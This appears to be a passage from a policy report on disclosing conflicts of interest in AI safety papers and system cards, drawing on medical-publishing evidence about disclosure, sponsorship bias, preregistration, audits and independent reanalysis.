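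Six authors of a study of Covid vaccines in *The BMJ* completed the ICMJE form in 2022. Their forms fill 18 pages, and none of them lists a single tie. At that rate, a paper with 60 authors would need 180 pages. Readers need a summary such as this one:

> Company X paid for this work and could have stopped its publication. Of the 60 authors, 41 work for Company X, and 40 of them hold equity in it. B. Author holds equity in Company Y worth $5,000 to $100,000. C. Author consulted for Company X in 2025. A member of D. Author's household works for Company X. The other 16 authors declare no ties.

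The summary begins with the company's power over the paper because that power affects every result. The full answers can go online, except for the confidential ones and the 41 employees' equity bands, which the editor keeps.

The summary should appear on the first page of a preprint, directly below the abstract, because people often read only that page, and a declaration after the references may be on page 40. On a system card, the summary should go below the title. Many system cards list no authors, so nobody can complete Part A. The company can still complete Part B and state how many of the people who ran the safety tests hold its equity.

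System cards and evaluation reports have badly needed such disclosures. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on how fully they described each of nine aspects of the evaluation. Process integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid and whether they had conflicts of interest, averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine. Only three reports gave any such details, mostly about people hired to provide a human baseline. Some evaluators have since disclosed much more, as METR did about its work at Anthropic.

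Staufer and colleagues propose a template for this information, which a developer could add as a section of an existing system card. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, also includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum information it lists for evaluators to share. Part B could supply the details in either case.

### A version that computers can read

Many journals store articles in a format called JATS, which labels each part of the text for computers. JATS4R's *Conflict-of-interest (COI) statements* advises putting the declaration in a footnote labelled "coi-statement" and shows how to link it to particular authors. It recommends this label over "conflict", which could suggest that the paper has a conflict even when the footnote denies one.

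With that label, a program can find every declaration in a journal but can't easily tell a grant from a shareholding, because the footnote is ordinary prose. The adapted form should therefore also produce a small data file with one line per published tie, for example:

`author 17; A2; Company X; March–September 2025; declared 5 December 2026`

Preprint servers and developers could post the same file beside a PDF. Researchers could then count ties across thousands of papers without repeating the searches that Bak-Coleman and colleagues had to do.

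Authors would also benefit from keeping their answers in one place. Medical authors can do this on Convey, a free AAMC website. OpenReview would be a natural place for AI authors to do the same, since it already stores the career histories of conference authors.

### Anonymous peer review

Referees for the AEA's peer-reviewed journals can read the authors' disclosure statements. A double-blind conference can't copy that rule directly, but it can treat the form's two parts differently. Only the program chairs see Part A until acceptance. Reviewers see Part B with roles instead of names, such as "the maker of a tested model gave $8,000 of credits and read the draft". Conference authors are used to hiding their identities in this way. Under the NeurIPS template, for example, they must cite their own earlier papers in the third person.

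Sometimes only one company could have done the work, as with a study of a closed model's internals. Part B would then identify the authors' employer, but the paper probably would too. The chairs can withhold an answer that would reveal more than the paper does.

### Time and signs of trouble

Nobody has timed authors filling in this form, so these estimates are guesses. An author with no ties might need five minutes, an employee of one developer ten, and someone with several small ties half an hour, mostly spent searching old emails. Part B might take an hour, or longer if the authors have to find and read a contract. By these guesses, the 60-author paper would take almost 11 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per author. The burden would be heavier for a small nonprofit, because the same few people complete Part B for every report. Staufer and colleagues raise this concern about their own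 template. A conference could time 20 volunteers before making the form compulsory.

An editor can spot many badly completed forms without investigating anyone. One of the six *BMJ* authors left item 13 blank, then certified that they had answered every question. An online form can prevent this by refusing blanks. Other signs need a person to notice them:

- An author's byline names only a university, but the author is well known for a company job. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 authors of an article on AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.
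- The acknowledgements thank a developer for credits, but B2 is "None".
- Every author gives the same answers in the same words, which suggests that one person filled in all the forms.
- The answer is an assurance, such as "our funders did not influence the results", with no funder named.
- B4 has a "Yes" with no explanation, or a "No" on a paper that mentions redactions.

The editor should respond to any of these with a question, since most have an innocent explanation. The AAMC advises journals to assume that authors are honest. The AEA suggests that an author who can't decide whether to list a tie imagine a journalist or colleague discovering it later. If the author or a reasonable person would be embarrassed to have left it out, the author should declare it.

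## Whether disclosure changes how readers weigh results

A completed disclosure form is useful to readers only if it changes how they judge the paper. Medical researchers have tested this since at least 2002, mostly by giving doctors the same text with different declarations. In some experiments, doctors rated a paper lower when the declaration listed a company tie. In the experiment closest to real publishing, peer reviewers gave similar scores whether or not they saw the declarations.

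### Doctors who marked papers down

For *Does declaration of competing interests affect readers' perceptions?* (2002), Chaudhry, Schroter and colleagues sent 300 randomly chosen *BMJ* readers a short report on how shingles pain affects daily life. In one version, the authors worked for an invented company and potentially held stock options in it. In the other, the same authors worked at a clinic and had no competing interest. Usable replies came from 170 readers.

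Readers of the company version rated the report lower on all five measures: interest, importance, relevance, validity and believability. The gap on each measure was probably at least roughly 0.3 points on the five-point scale, because a smaller gap would not have been statistically significant with about 85 people in each group and a typical spread of answers.

Doubting a company employee's data makes sense, but an author's job doesn't affect how relevant shingles is to a doctor's patients. The tie seems to have lowered readers' opinion of the whole report instead of making them suspicious of particular claims. The company's authors had both jobs there and possible stock options, so the trial can't show which mattered more to readers.

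Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues (2019) report in *Effect of different financial competing interest statements on readers' perceptions* that a second *BMJ* trial, published in 2004, also found that financial interests made research less credible to readers.

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether doctors weigh the funder separately from the quality of a trial. They wrote abstracts about three made-up drugs and showed them to 269 American specialists in internal medicine. Some trials had strong methods and others weak, differing in randomisation, sample size and dropout rates. The abstracts named a drug company as the funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody. In the company version, the lead author also had financial ties.

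The physicians were more willing to prescribe a drug after a high-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one (odds ratio 3.07). Company funding roughly halved the odds that they would be willing to prescribe it, compared with NIH funding (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71), and it did so for strong trials as well as weak ones. If half of the physicians would have prescribed a drug after an NIH trial, about a third would have done so after the same trial with company funding.

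That worried the researchers. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should mainly determine its credibility. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had helped introduce the ICMJE form, published an editorial, "Believe the Data", with the study. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on the journal's blog, took the doctors' side. The doctors were right if sponsors can bias a trial in ways that its methods section doesn't reveal, and the evidence on sponsorship suggests that they can.

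### Trials that found no clear effect

Other experiments found that readers discounted results little or not at all when a conflict was declared. Schroter and colleagues describe one in which American physicians read an abstract with good results for a new drug. The declared conflict made no significant difference to how likely they were to prescribe it, although most said, when asked directly, they should discount information from conflicted authors to some degree.

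*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial, gave French general practitioners abstracts of drug trials without telling them what it was testing. Adding the funding source, with or without the authors' conflicts of interest, made no significant difference to the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. The confidence intervals were wide, however, so the trial could have missed a real effect.

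In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a 2019 trial, 393 Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of abstracts at 4.64 on average with a disclosure of industry funding and 4.76 without one. The difference of 0.12 could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.47). The result itself had a much larger effect, with positive results rated 0.81 points less credible than negative ones. Psychiatrists may already be skeptical of positive drug results, regardless of who funded the study.

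Schroter and colleagues then tested clinical reviews, which give doctors practical advice. They invited 10,889 British doctors, of whom 749 completed the survey without knowing its purpose. Each doctor read an article on gout or dyspepsia. In some versions, one of the three authors had received lecture fees and travel, consulting and advisory fees, or research funding from an invented company. In the rest, that author had no competing interests.

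None of the statements significantly changed doctors' confidence in the article. The only clear difference was that readers of the gout article found it less interesting when the author had consulted for the company and sat on its advisory board. The trial had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a modest effect.

### Peer reviewers with real manuscripts

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which sent 1,480 research manuscripts out for review between June 2014 and January 2018. Software randomly decided whether each manuscript's first reviewer would receive the authors' ICMJE disclosures, then alternated for later reviewers, so the researchers could compare reviewers of the same paper. Reviewing was double-blind, as at the big AI conferences,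 and the journal's editors didn't know about the trial.

The reviewers scored each manuscript's overall desirability for publication from 1 to 5. Across the 888 manuscripts reviewed both with and without disclosures, the average score was 2.74 with them and 2.70 without. For the 319 manuscripts whose authors had declared a competing interest, reviewers who knew about it gave an average of 2.96 and the others gave 2.85. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so any average penalty was probably tiny. The journal's editors had earlier said they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision.

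Seven other scores, including those for methods and objectivity, also barely changed. The largest difference was in the score for whether the abstract accurately reflected the study, on which reviewers given the disclosures were 0.10 points more generous. That difference could be due to chance, since eight scores were compared.

In a follow-up survey, 78% of these reviewers remembered seeing the disclosures, so most had not simply missed the email. Reviewers generally thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. But reviewers who received the disclosures only afterwards barely changed their scores when they could say how they would have scored the paper. Of 221 reviewers who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the disclosures had not affected those comments at all.

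These reviewers may not have thought the ties were serious. When asked whether they agreed that the authors had significant conflicts, they gave papers with declared ties an average of 2.11 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Many of the ties were mild by AI safety standards. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared tie, only 115 reported commercial funding, while 140 reported government funding.

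Disclosing commercial funding didn't lower the scores either. Reviewers who knew about it gave those manuscripts 2.88, and reviewers who didn't know gave them 2.85. John and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to compare types of funder reliably, but the interval for the difference (−0.24 to 0.30) makes a penalty of 0.4 points unlikely.

It is harder to predict how reviewers would treat a paper whose authors all held seven-figure stakes in the company whose model they tested. A conference could find out by repeating the emergency medicine experiment. Each paper usually has at least three reviewers, so the software could send Part B of the adapted form, without names, to a random half of them, and the chairs could compare the scores. This would cost little, and the chairs would learn how disclosure affects reviewers in their own field, which can't be inferred from the emergency medicine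 results.

### Why surveys and real reviews differ

John and colleagues suggest two reasons why surveys may exaggerate the discount. Many surveys show participants several abstracts in a row with different disclosures, which makes the funder stand out. Doctors also know that they are expected to distrust industry money. Both conditions held in Kesselheim's study, where each physician read about several trials and, according to NEJM, knew that the study was about funding disclosure. The American physicians who said they should discount, but didn't, fit the second explanation well.

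These reasons don't fully explain the shingles experiment. Its readers knew that someone was studying them, but each saw only one version of one report, and they still gave lower ratings when the authors worked for the company. The strength of the tie may matter more. Those authors were employees who might own stock options. In the gout and dyspepsia articles, only one of the three authors had a tie, which was weaker, and readers learned of it just before the references. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011), clinicians found research described as having several conflicts at once 31% less credible.

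If the strength of a tie is what matters to readers, they should react more to a developer's employees than to a professor with API credits. They would be right to, but then the ties with the largest effect would be those readers can already guess from the byline, and declaring the less visible ones would change little.

Readers also differ in how much other information they have. Someone reading only a 250-word abstract has little else to judge the results by, so the funder's name counts for a lot. A peer reviewer has the full methods and results, and may think that any bias would be visible there. That is a reasonable assumption about a flawed control group, but not about a test that the company ran and left out of the paper.

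Reviewers may also not know what to do with a disclosure. John and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on whether a reviewer who learns of a serious conflict should recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or consult another expert. They suggest editors could bring in an extra reviewer or a methods specialist for such papers.

More specific disclosures might also help. A reviewer told that "Company X chose the test questions" can ask whether those questions were too easy, while "Company X funded this work" gives them nothing to check. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the guide to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, calls for this kind of detail, much as ICMJE's role-of-funder statement does.

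Readers also need to know what the conflicted authors did. *Consistency of Financial Interest Disclosures in the Biomedical Literature*, a 2008 study of papers on coronary stents, found that only 1.3% of research articles described each author's contribution. On a safety paper with 25 authors from a developer and 15 from universities, it matters a lot which group scored the model's answers.

Reviewers would plausibly use such details more than they use a list of payments, but the trials described here can't confirm this because they tested declarations of ties and funding.

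### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. These estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, and other students who had examined it closely advised them. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high.

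Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with the conflict suggested about $20 if the estimator didn't know about it, and about $24 if the estimator did. Disclosure therefore made the advice worse. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were about a dollar higher than those of estimators who didn't know. Overall, disclosure benefited the advisers and harmed the estimators it was supposed to protect.

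Schroter and colleagues mention two possible explanations for such effects. Conflicted authors may feel a "moral release" after declaring the conflict, or they may exaggerate because they expect readers to discount what they say. Similarly, an AI developer's employee could make the strongest case for the company's safeguard and expect readers to adjust for it because they know who the employer is.

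*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when people could decide in private, so it should matter little to someone reading a paper alone, but it could affect an official who meets an evaluator face to face.

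Disclosure can increase trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that blog readers could take a disclosed conflict as a sign of expertise, especially when they didn't think about it carefully. This seems a real risk in AI safety, where a developer's employees also know how its model works.

The coin jars and blog posts used in these experiments differ greatly from research papers. A scientist who exaggerates has to get past reviewers and may lose a reputation built over years, while the student advisers had little to lose. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) also found that disclosure had a benefit when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, because having to disclose it made them more likely to refuse. An evaluator who is offered a consulting contract by a developer has that choice, but an employee of the developer can avoid the conflict only by leaving.

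An editor can limit the harm by not treating a declaration as permission to overstate. Asking authors what they tested and left out also gives them less room to exaggerate than asking who pays them. Readers can't adjust for ties that authors don't declare, and the audit of social media research suggests there are many such ties.

### How much sponsorship changes results

Readers also need to know how much to discount results. The best evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. The review covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach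 favourable conclusions.

The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). An earlier study, *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003), found that the odds of a trial recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding as with nonprofit funding. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4). Neither the size of the drug's effect nor its side effects seemed to explain the difference. Readers can correct for this kind of bias by ignoring the recommendation and reading the numbers.

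Readers can't do much about bias that the usual checks on a study's methods miss. Lundh and colleagues concluded that those checks don't explain the difference between sponsored and other studies. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor could produce this difference, including framing the question, designing and running the study, analysing the data, reporting selectively and putting a favourable "spin" on the conclusions. For example, a company can run a trial with sound methods but test its drug against a weak competitor.

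The sceptical physicians in Kesselheim's study had good reason to trust a company-funded trial somewhat less than an NIH-funded trial with the same reported methods. Drazen's advice to believe the data is safe only for readers who know they are seeing all of the data.

The Cochrane figures can't be assumed to apply to AI, because Lundh and colleagues covered only drugs and medical devices, and their searches ended in 2015. *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, Global Family Doctor's summary for general practitioners, notes that the reviewers could not combine 19 papers on the size of effects because the papers reported their data differently and their results varied.

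AI research also differs from drug research in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller. A drug trial can take years, but a developer can often repeat a safety test in an afternoon, which makes it much easier to keep only the best result. Outsiders can run their own trial of a drug on the market, but they often can't repeat a test of a closed model's internals. It is usually clear which result a drug company wants, whereas an AI developer may gain from reporting that its own model misbehaved. The bias could well be larger than in medicine for claims that a model is safe or a safeguard works, but even its direction is uncertain for reports of misbehaviour.

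### What one reported pass is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. A safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 450 of the 500 safe ones would pass, and so would 150 of the 500 unsafe ones. If the reader knows only that a model passed, the probability that it is safe is 450 out of 600, or 75%.

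If the sponsor runs three independent tests of this kind and reports only a pass, the calculation changes. A safe model has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of passing at least one test, and an unsafe model has a 65.7% chance (1 − 0.7³). The probability that the model is safe is now 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.657), or about 60%. The published test is the same, and its description can be entirely accurate, but it is worth less than half as much as evidence. With ten tests, the probability would be 51%, and the reported pass would provide almost no evidence of safety.

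The 60% is an average over very different cases, and a reader who knew all three results could do much better:

| Passes out of three | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 96% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 18.9% | 56% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 44.1% | 6% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 34.3% | 0.3% |

A sponsor's report that "the model passed" could match any of the first three rows. If the model passed all three tests, hiding two of them makes it look worse than it should. If it passed only one, it is almost certainly unsafe, and the reader can't tell this from the report.

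Knowing the funder helps readers, but much less than knowing how many tests were passed. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran three tests and reported only a pass, and a 10% chance that an outside evaluator did. Otherwise, they ran one test and would have reported whatever it found. A pass should then leave you 66% confident if it comes from the developer and 73% if it comes from the evaluator. Knowing the funder changes your confidence by about seven percentage points, whereas knowing the number of passes can change it from 96% to 6%.

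Readers can't use Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 to discount company results, because the same ratio could justify either less or more confidence in a pass. In the original example, 60% of all models pass, and a model that passes has a 75% chance of being safe. If company tests produced passes 1.27 times as often, about 76% of models would pass. The extra passes might all come from unsafe models, because the companies chose easier tests or hid failures. A reported pass would then mean a 59% chance that the model is safe. If the companies instead had safer models to begin with, a pass would mean a 91% chance.

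Besides the number of tests, readers need to know who chose them and how well they separate safe models from unsafe ones. If a sponsor runs a single test but picks an easy one, which unsafe models pass 60% of the time, a model that passes again has only a 60% probability of being safe. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If three tests always gave the same result, hiding two of them would leave the probability at 75%. Most sets of real tests are partly correlated, since a model that resists one kind of attack is more likely to resist a similar one.

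Nobody will know these percentages exactly for a real model, but an editor can still ask for the facts that matter most, which are what tests went unpublished (question B6 on the adapted form) and who chose the questions (B3). The authors may not know about every test their company ran, so their count of tests will be more reliable if the developer registered them in advance. The summary below the abstract should give this count beside the funder's name, for example: "Company X paid for this work and chose the tests. The authors know of three tests of the main claim, and the model passed one."

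## What to require besides a form

An author can fill in the adapted form truthfully without knowing how many tests the company ran, and another can deliberately leave out a consulting contract. Editors, conference chairs and funders can check what authors report or set conditions on the research itself. A check may take an afternoon, but repeating a study can cost as much as the original.

### Spot audits and penalties

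The easiest measure is to compare the declarations in a random sample of papers with public records, which can reveal forgotten and hidden ties. Eisner, Humphreys and colleagues (2015), in *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests*, did this for 134 articles about four programmes for families and young people, each co-written by the programme's developer. In 92 of them, the disclosure was missing, incomplete or partly misleading. After the researchers wrote to the journals, editors published corrections for 65 of the 92. In 16 of those 65 cases, the journal had mishandled a declaration the authors had submitted, so an editor should search the journal's files before accusing anyone.

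Checking 50 papers is enough for a first estimate of how common undeclared ties are. If 20 of them had one, the true share would probably be between 28% and 54%. But a small audit catches few individual offenders. If a conference checks 5% of its papers, an author who hides a tie in four papers has only a 19% chance that any of them will be checked.

Penalties can partly make up for those low odds. *Embracing Scrutiny*, a 2004 editorial in the journal *Environmental Health Perspectives*, announced a three-year publication ban for authors who deliberately hid a financial interest. The journal would retract the paper if it would have rejected the manuscript given full disclosure. Otherwise it would publish an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. Under this rule, a conference that promises not to reject papers over declared ties would never retract one just because an author had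 hidden a salary. It might retract one if the authors had hidden a failed test, since reviewers could have rejected the paper over that.

Journals rarely act on an undisclosed competing interest alone. In *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, Bočina, Mijatović and Marušić (2026) searched Retraction Watch, a database of withdrawn papers, and found 886 notices that cited a conflict of interest. The conflict was the only stated reason for 95 of them: 32 retractions, 11 corrections and 52 expressions of concern. The database's coverage of corrections is patchy, so there were probably more corrections than this. Half of all the retractions came more than two and a half years after publication, by which time an AI developer would have replaced the model being studied several times. A dated correction within weeks would help readers more than a retraction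 years later.

Only the company can correct its system card, but anyone can audit it. The outside evaluators named in the card are the best people to check Part B, because they know what terms they agreed to.

### Registers of interests

Auditors work much faster if someone has already collected the payments in one place. In *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting*, Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues (2022) compared presenters' declarations at an orthopaedic surgeons' conference with the American Open Payments register and found inconsistencies for 482 of 1,380 authors (35%). Some of these may be errors or differences in classification, but a conference could use such a list to decide which authors to ask about their declarations.

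Open Payments works because companies that don't report risk large fines, as *Industry payments to physician journal editors* explains. Britain relied on voluntary registers instead. According to *Improving medical research in the United Kingdom*, hardly any doctors had joined the doctors' register by 2020 because they had little to gain. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* (Dunn, Coiera and colleagues, 2016) argues for public registries of researchers' interests, but the British experience suggests that whoever pays should have to report.

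AI developers have no such duty, but they sponsor conferences, which gives the conferences some leverage. Conferences could ask every sponsor to publish a yearly list of the researchers who received its grants, credits or special access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had won its awards or fellowships, while only 472 publications by independent academics in OpenAlex acknowledged Meta's money. The first number counts people and the second counts publications, but an auditor could still use the gap to decide where to check for missing disclosures.

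A payer's list would also cover evaluators whose work appears only in system cards. It would leave out shares that an author bought on the market or kept after leaving a company, so authors would still have to report those themselves.

### Registering tests before running them

If researchers run 20 experiments and publish only the one that succeeded, auditing their declarations won't reveal the other 19. Requiring them to register every planned study publicly before starting it can. ICMJE journals generally refuse to publish clinical trials that weren't registered by the time the first patient consented. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* states that one purpose of this rule is to prevent selective publication and reporting, and that registering a trial when submitting the manuscript does nothing for that purpose.

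Heart trials found benefits much less often after the main American trial registry opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration probably explains part of this drop, because researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. But standard treatment also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

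Many researchers ignored the rule. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a meta-analysis, estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Registered trials can also go without posted results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that fewer than a quarter of completed trials from before 2007 had posted results on the American registry, compared with 36% for 2007, when the registry added a results database. A register of AI tests should have a space for results from the start, and show when it is empty.

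AI experiments need registration more than most research because researchers can repeat them for so little money. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an arbitrary number in a question shifts a model's answer towards it, a bias known in people as anchoring. She ran the experiment in 2,430 defensible ways, varying the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Researchers using her template for registering such studies state the exact model version, the full prompts, the rule for handling refusals and how many prompts they tried beforehand. The number of prompts tried matters most for developers, which can test designs in private.

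*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering the protocol before the models it will be tested on exist. The researchers tried their method on 14 models, then registered the protocol on March 25, 2026, along with a rule for which future models would count. Six eligible models came out afterwards, and the first provided the confirmatory test, so the researchers couldn't have chosen a protocol to suit its results. This works less well for a developer, which may have its next model for months before anyone else does and so would have to register before that model finished training.

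Registration can also give false reassurance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a large study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academics, who pointed to their registered plans as evidence that they had hidden nothing. One of the resulting papers disclosed about three dozen deviations from the plan. But during the study Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it users saw, and this emerged only later. An AI developer could similarly tighten a model's safeguards for the week of a test. Authors should therefore report any changes to the tested system as well as to the plan.

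Developers can report registration in their system cards without needing a journal editor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for developers' tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One item covers what results would disprove the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, but none stated such conditions concretely. All three predate the standard. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, covers whether a test's makers published a dated plan before building it.

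Some plans, such as a list of questions about pathogens, are too dangerous to publish. A developer could give the plan to a government AI institute, which would publish the date and later confirm that the tests followed it. The institute should also publish how many plans it holds, because otherwise a developer could deposit ten and reveal only the one that succeeded.

### An outside author with the raw data

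A sponsor can follow its plan and still present the results in a flattering way. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) studied what Merck told the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths in trials of rofecoxib, the painkiller sold as Vioxx. In July 2001 the company reported 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on the drug and 17 among 1,075 on a placebo. The figures came from an "on-treatment" analysis, which excludes deaths after patients stop taking the pills. Psaty and Kronmal concluded that this made the risk look smaller, and that Merck had been slow to share other analyses of the deaths.

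In an AI study, the equivalent might be leaving out conversations that crashed or that the model ended early. An author who received only the summary table could not detect the omission, but one with the complete logs could count every run. This is the case for copying ICMJE's rule that an academic author must have accessed the primary data. The rule is easy to follow if the team already includes an academic, but considerably harder if the company has to find one.

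A rule on data access fails if the sponsor's contract contradicts it. ICMJE editors published guidelines on sponsors' contracts in 2001, and researchers at Duke University then surveyed 108 institutions about their agreements with drug companies. KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies* (2002) reports that the contracts largely did not follow the guidelines. An editor should ask to see the clause on data access, which takes a minute to read.

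The company may also supply incomplete data. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, had already written several papers when they learned that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the academics had nothing to compare the data with. For an AI study, the outside author should rerun a random sample of the tests and check that the results match the logs.

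Companies can also choose outside authors they expect to be friendly, so those authors need to complete the disclosure form too. For a system card, the developer could name an outsider who has seen the raw results and publish that person's signed statement. Staff from the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI could sign such a statement if their contracts allowed it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar statement when a developer leaves out sensitive details.

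### JAMA's independent statisticians

From 2005 to 2013, *JAMA* also required a statistician at an academic institution to reanalyse a trial's raw data if a company had sponsored the trial and its own staff had analysed the data. American Medical News (2010) quotes the editor, Catherine DeAngelis, on why the statistician had to be an academic: if anyone doubted the analysis, the editor could call the dean. An editor could not do this with an analysis by an AI company's own staff, because the company has no dean.

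Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, counted randomised trials in three journals for the three years before and after the rule began.

| Journal | Trials with industry support, before | After | Other trials, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 | 63 | 71 | 70 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 | 196 | 103 | 80 |
| *The Lancet* | 106 | 129 | 93 | 81 |

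*JAMA* lost 44 industry trials and almost no others, while its two rivals gained 64. Wager and colleagues couldn't tell whether *JAMA* had received fewer industry trials or rejected more, because it couldn't provide acceptance rates by type of funder. The obvious explanation is that companies sent their trials elsewhere, and there had been rumours of a boycott. However, the steepest fall was in trials that companies had only partly funded or had merely supplied with drugs, which is strange because academics usually analyse those trials anyway.

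No other major journal adopted the rule, and Howard Bauchner, DeAngelis's successor, dropped it in June 2013. Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013) quotes his reasons, which included better reporting of trials and the finding that the extra analyses had rarely changed results in the previous two years. The rule may have been useless, or it may have worked as a deterrent, because companies that know someone will recheck their numbers have good reason to get them right. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* cites this deterrence argument for independent analysis. The finding therefore doesn't prove, as the blog claimed, that company-sponsored science is of very high quality.

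*JAMA* kept a deterrent that takes less work, the right to request the entire dataset and analyse it. An AI conference could reserve the same right and use it on a random sample of papers, for example one in ten of those in which a developer's employees report that their own model is safe. Rescoring saved answers usually takes hours, whereas reanalysing a drug trial can take a statistician weeks.

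The closest counterpart in AI is a proposal by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Authors would list every claim that a frontier model is safe enough, and say what outsiders need in order to check it. By default they would publish the prompts, code and scoring rules. If publishing these was dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven people would examine them instead. If the panel couldn't see them either, the claim could stay in the paper as background, but the authors couldn't use it to argue that the model was below a danger threshold or ready for release.

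The last rule is the most useful because it places no burden on the conference and gives companies a reason to share. The panel would be harder to run. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose limiting its pilot to five papers a year and admit that few qualified people are independent of the companies. *JAMA*'s experience suggests that ICML and ICLR should adopt such a rule at the same time as NeurIPS, or developers may send their papers to whichever conference requires the least.

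Even a joint rule wouldn't cover system cards, but outsiders can sometimes reanalyse what a card already contains. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on biology and chemistry tests only with those of older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of one test, but readers learn much more about the danger from it than from a comparison with older models.

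### Replication by a team with no ties

Re-analysis can't correct a badly chosen test, because it starts from the sponsor's data, but a new team replicating the study can choose its own test. Vaccaro cites a 2015 replication project in psychology in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results. Only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, but such a large drop suggests that many of the findings were weaker than they looked.

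A different test can reveal a difference between models that a developer's report misses. OpenAI's report on o3 included a virology test in a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. According to Reed and colleagues, SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used its harder recommended version, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virus laboratory, and re-analysing OpenAI's scores could not have corrected that impression.

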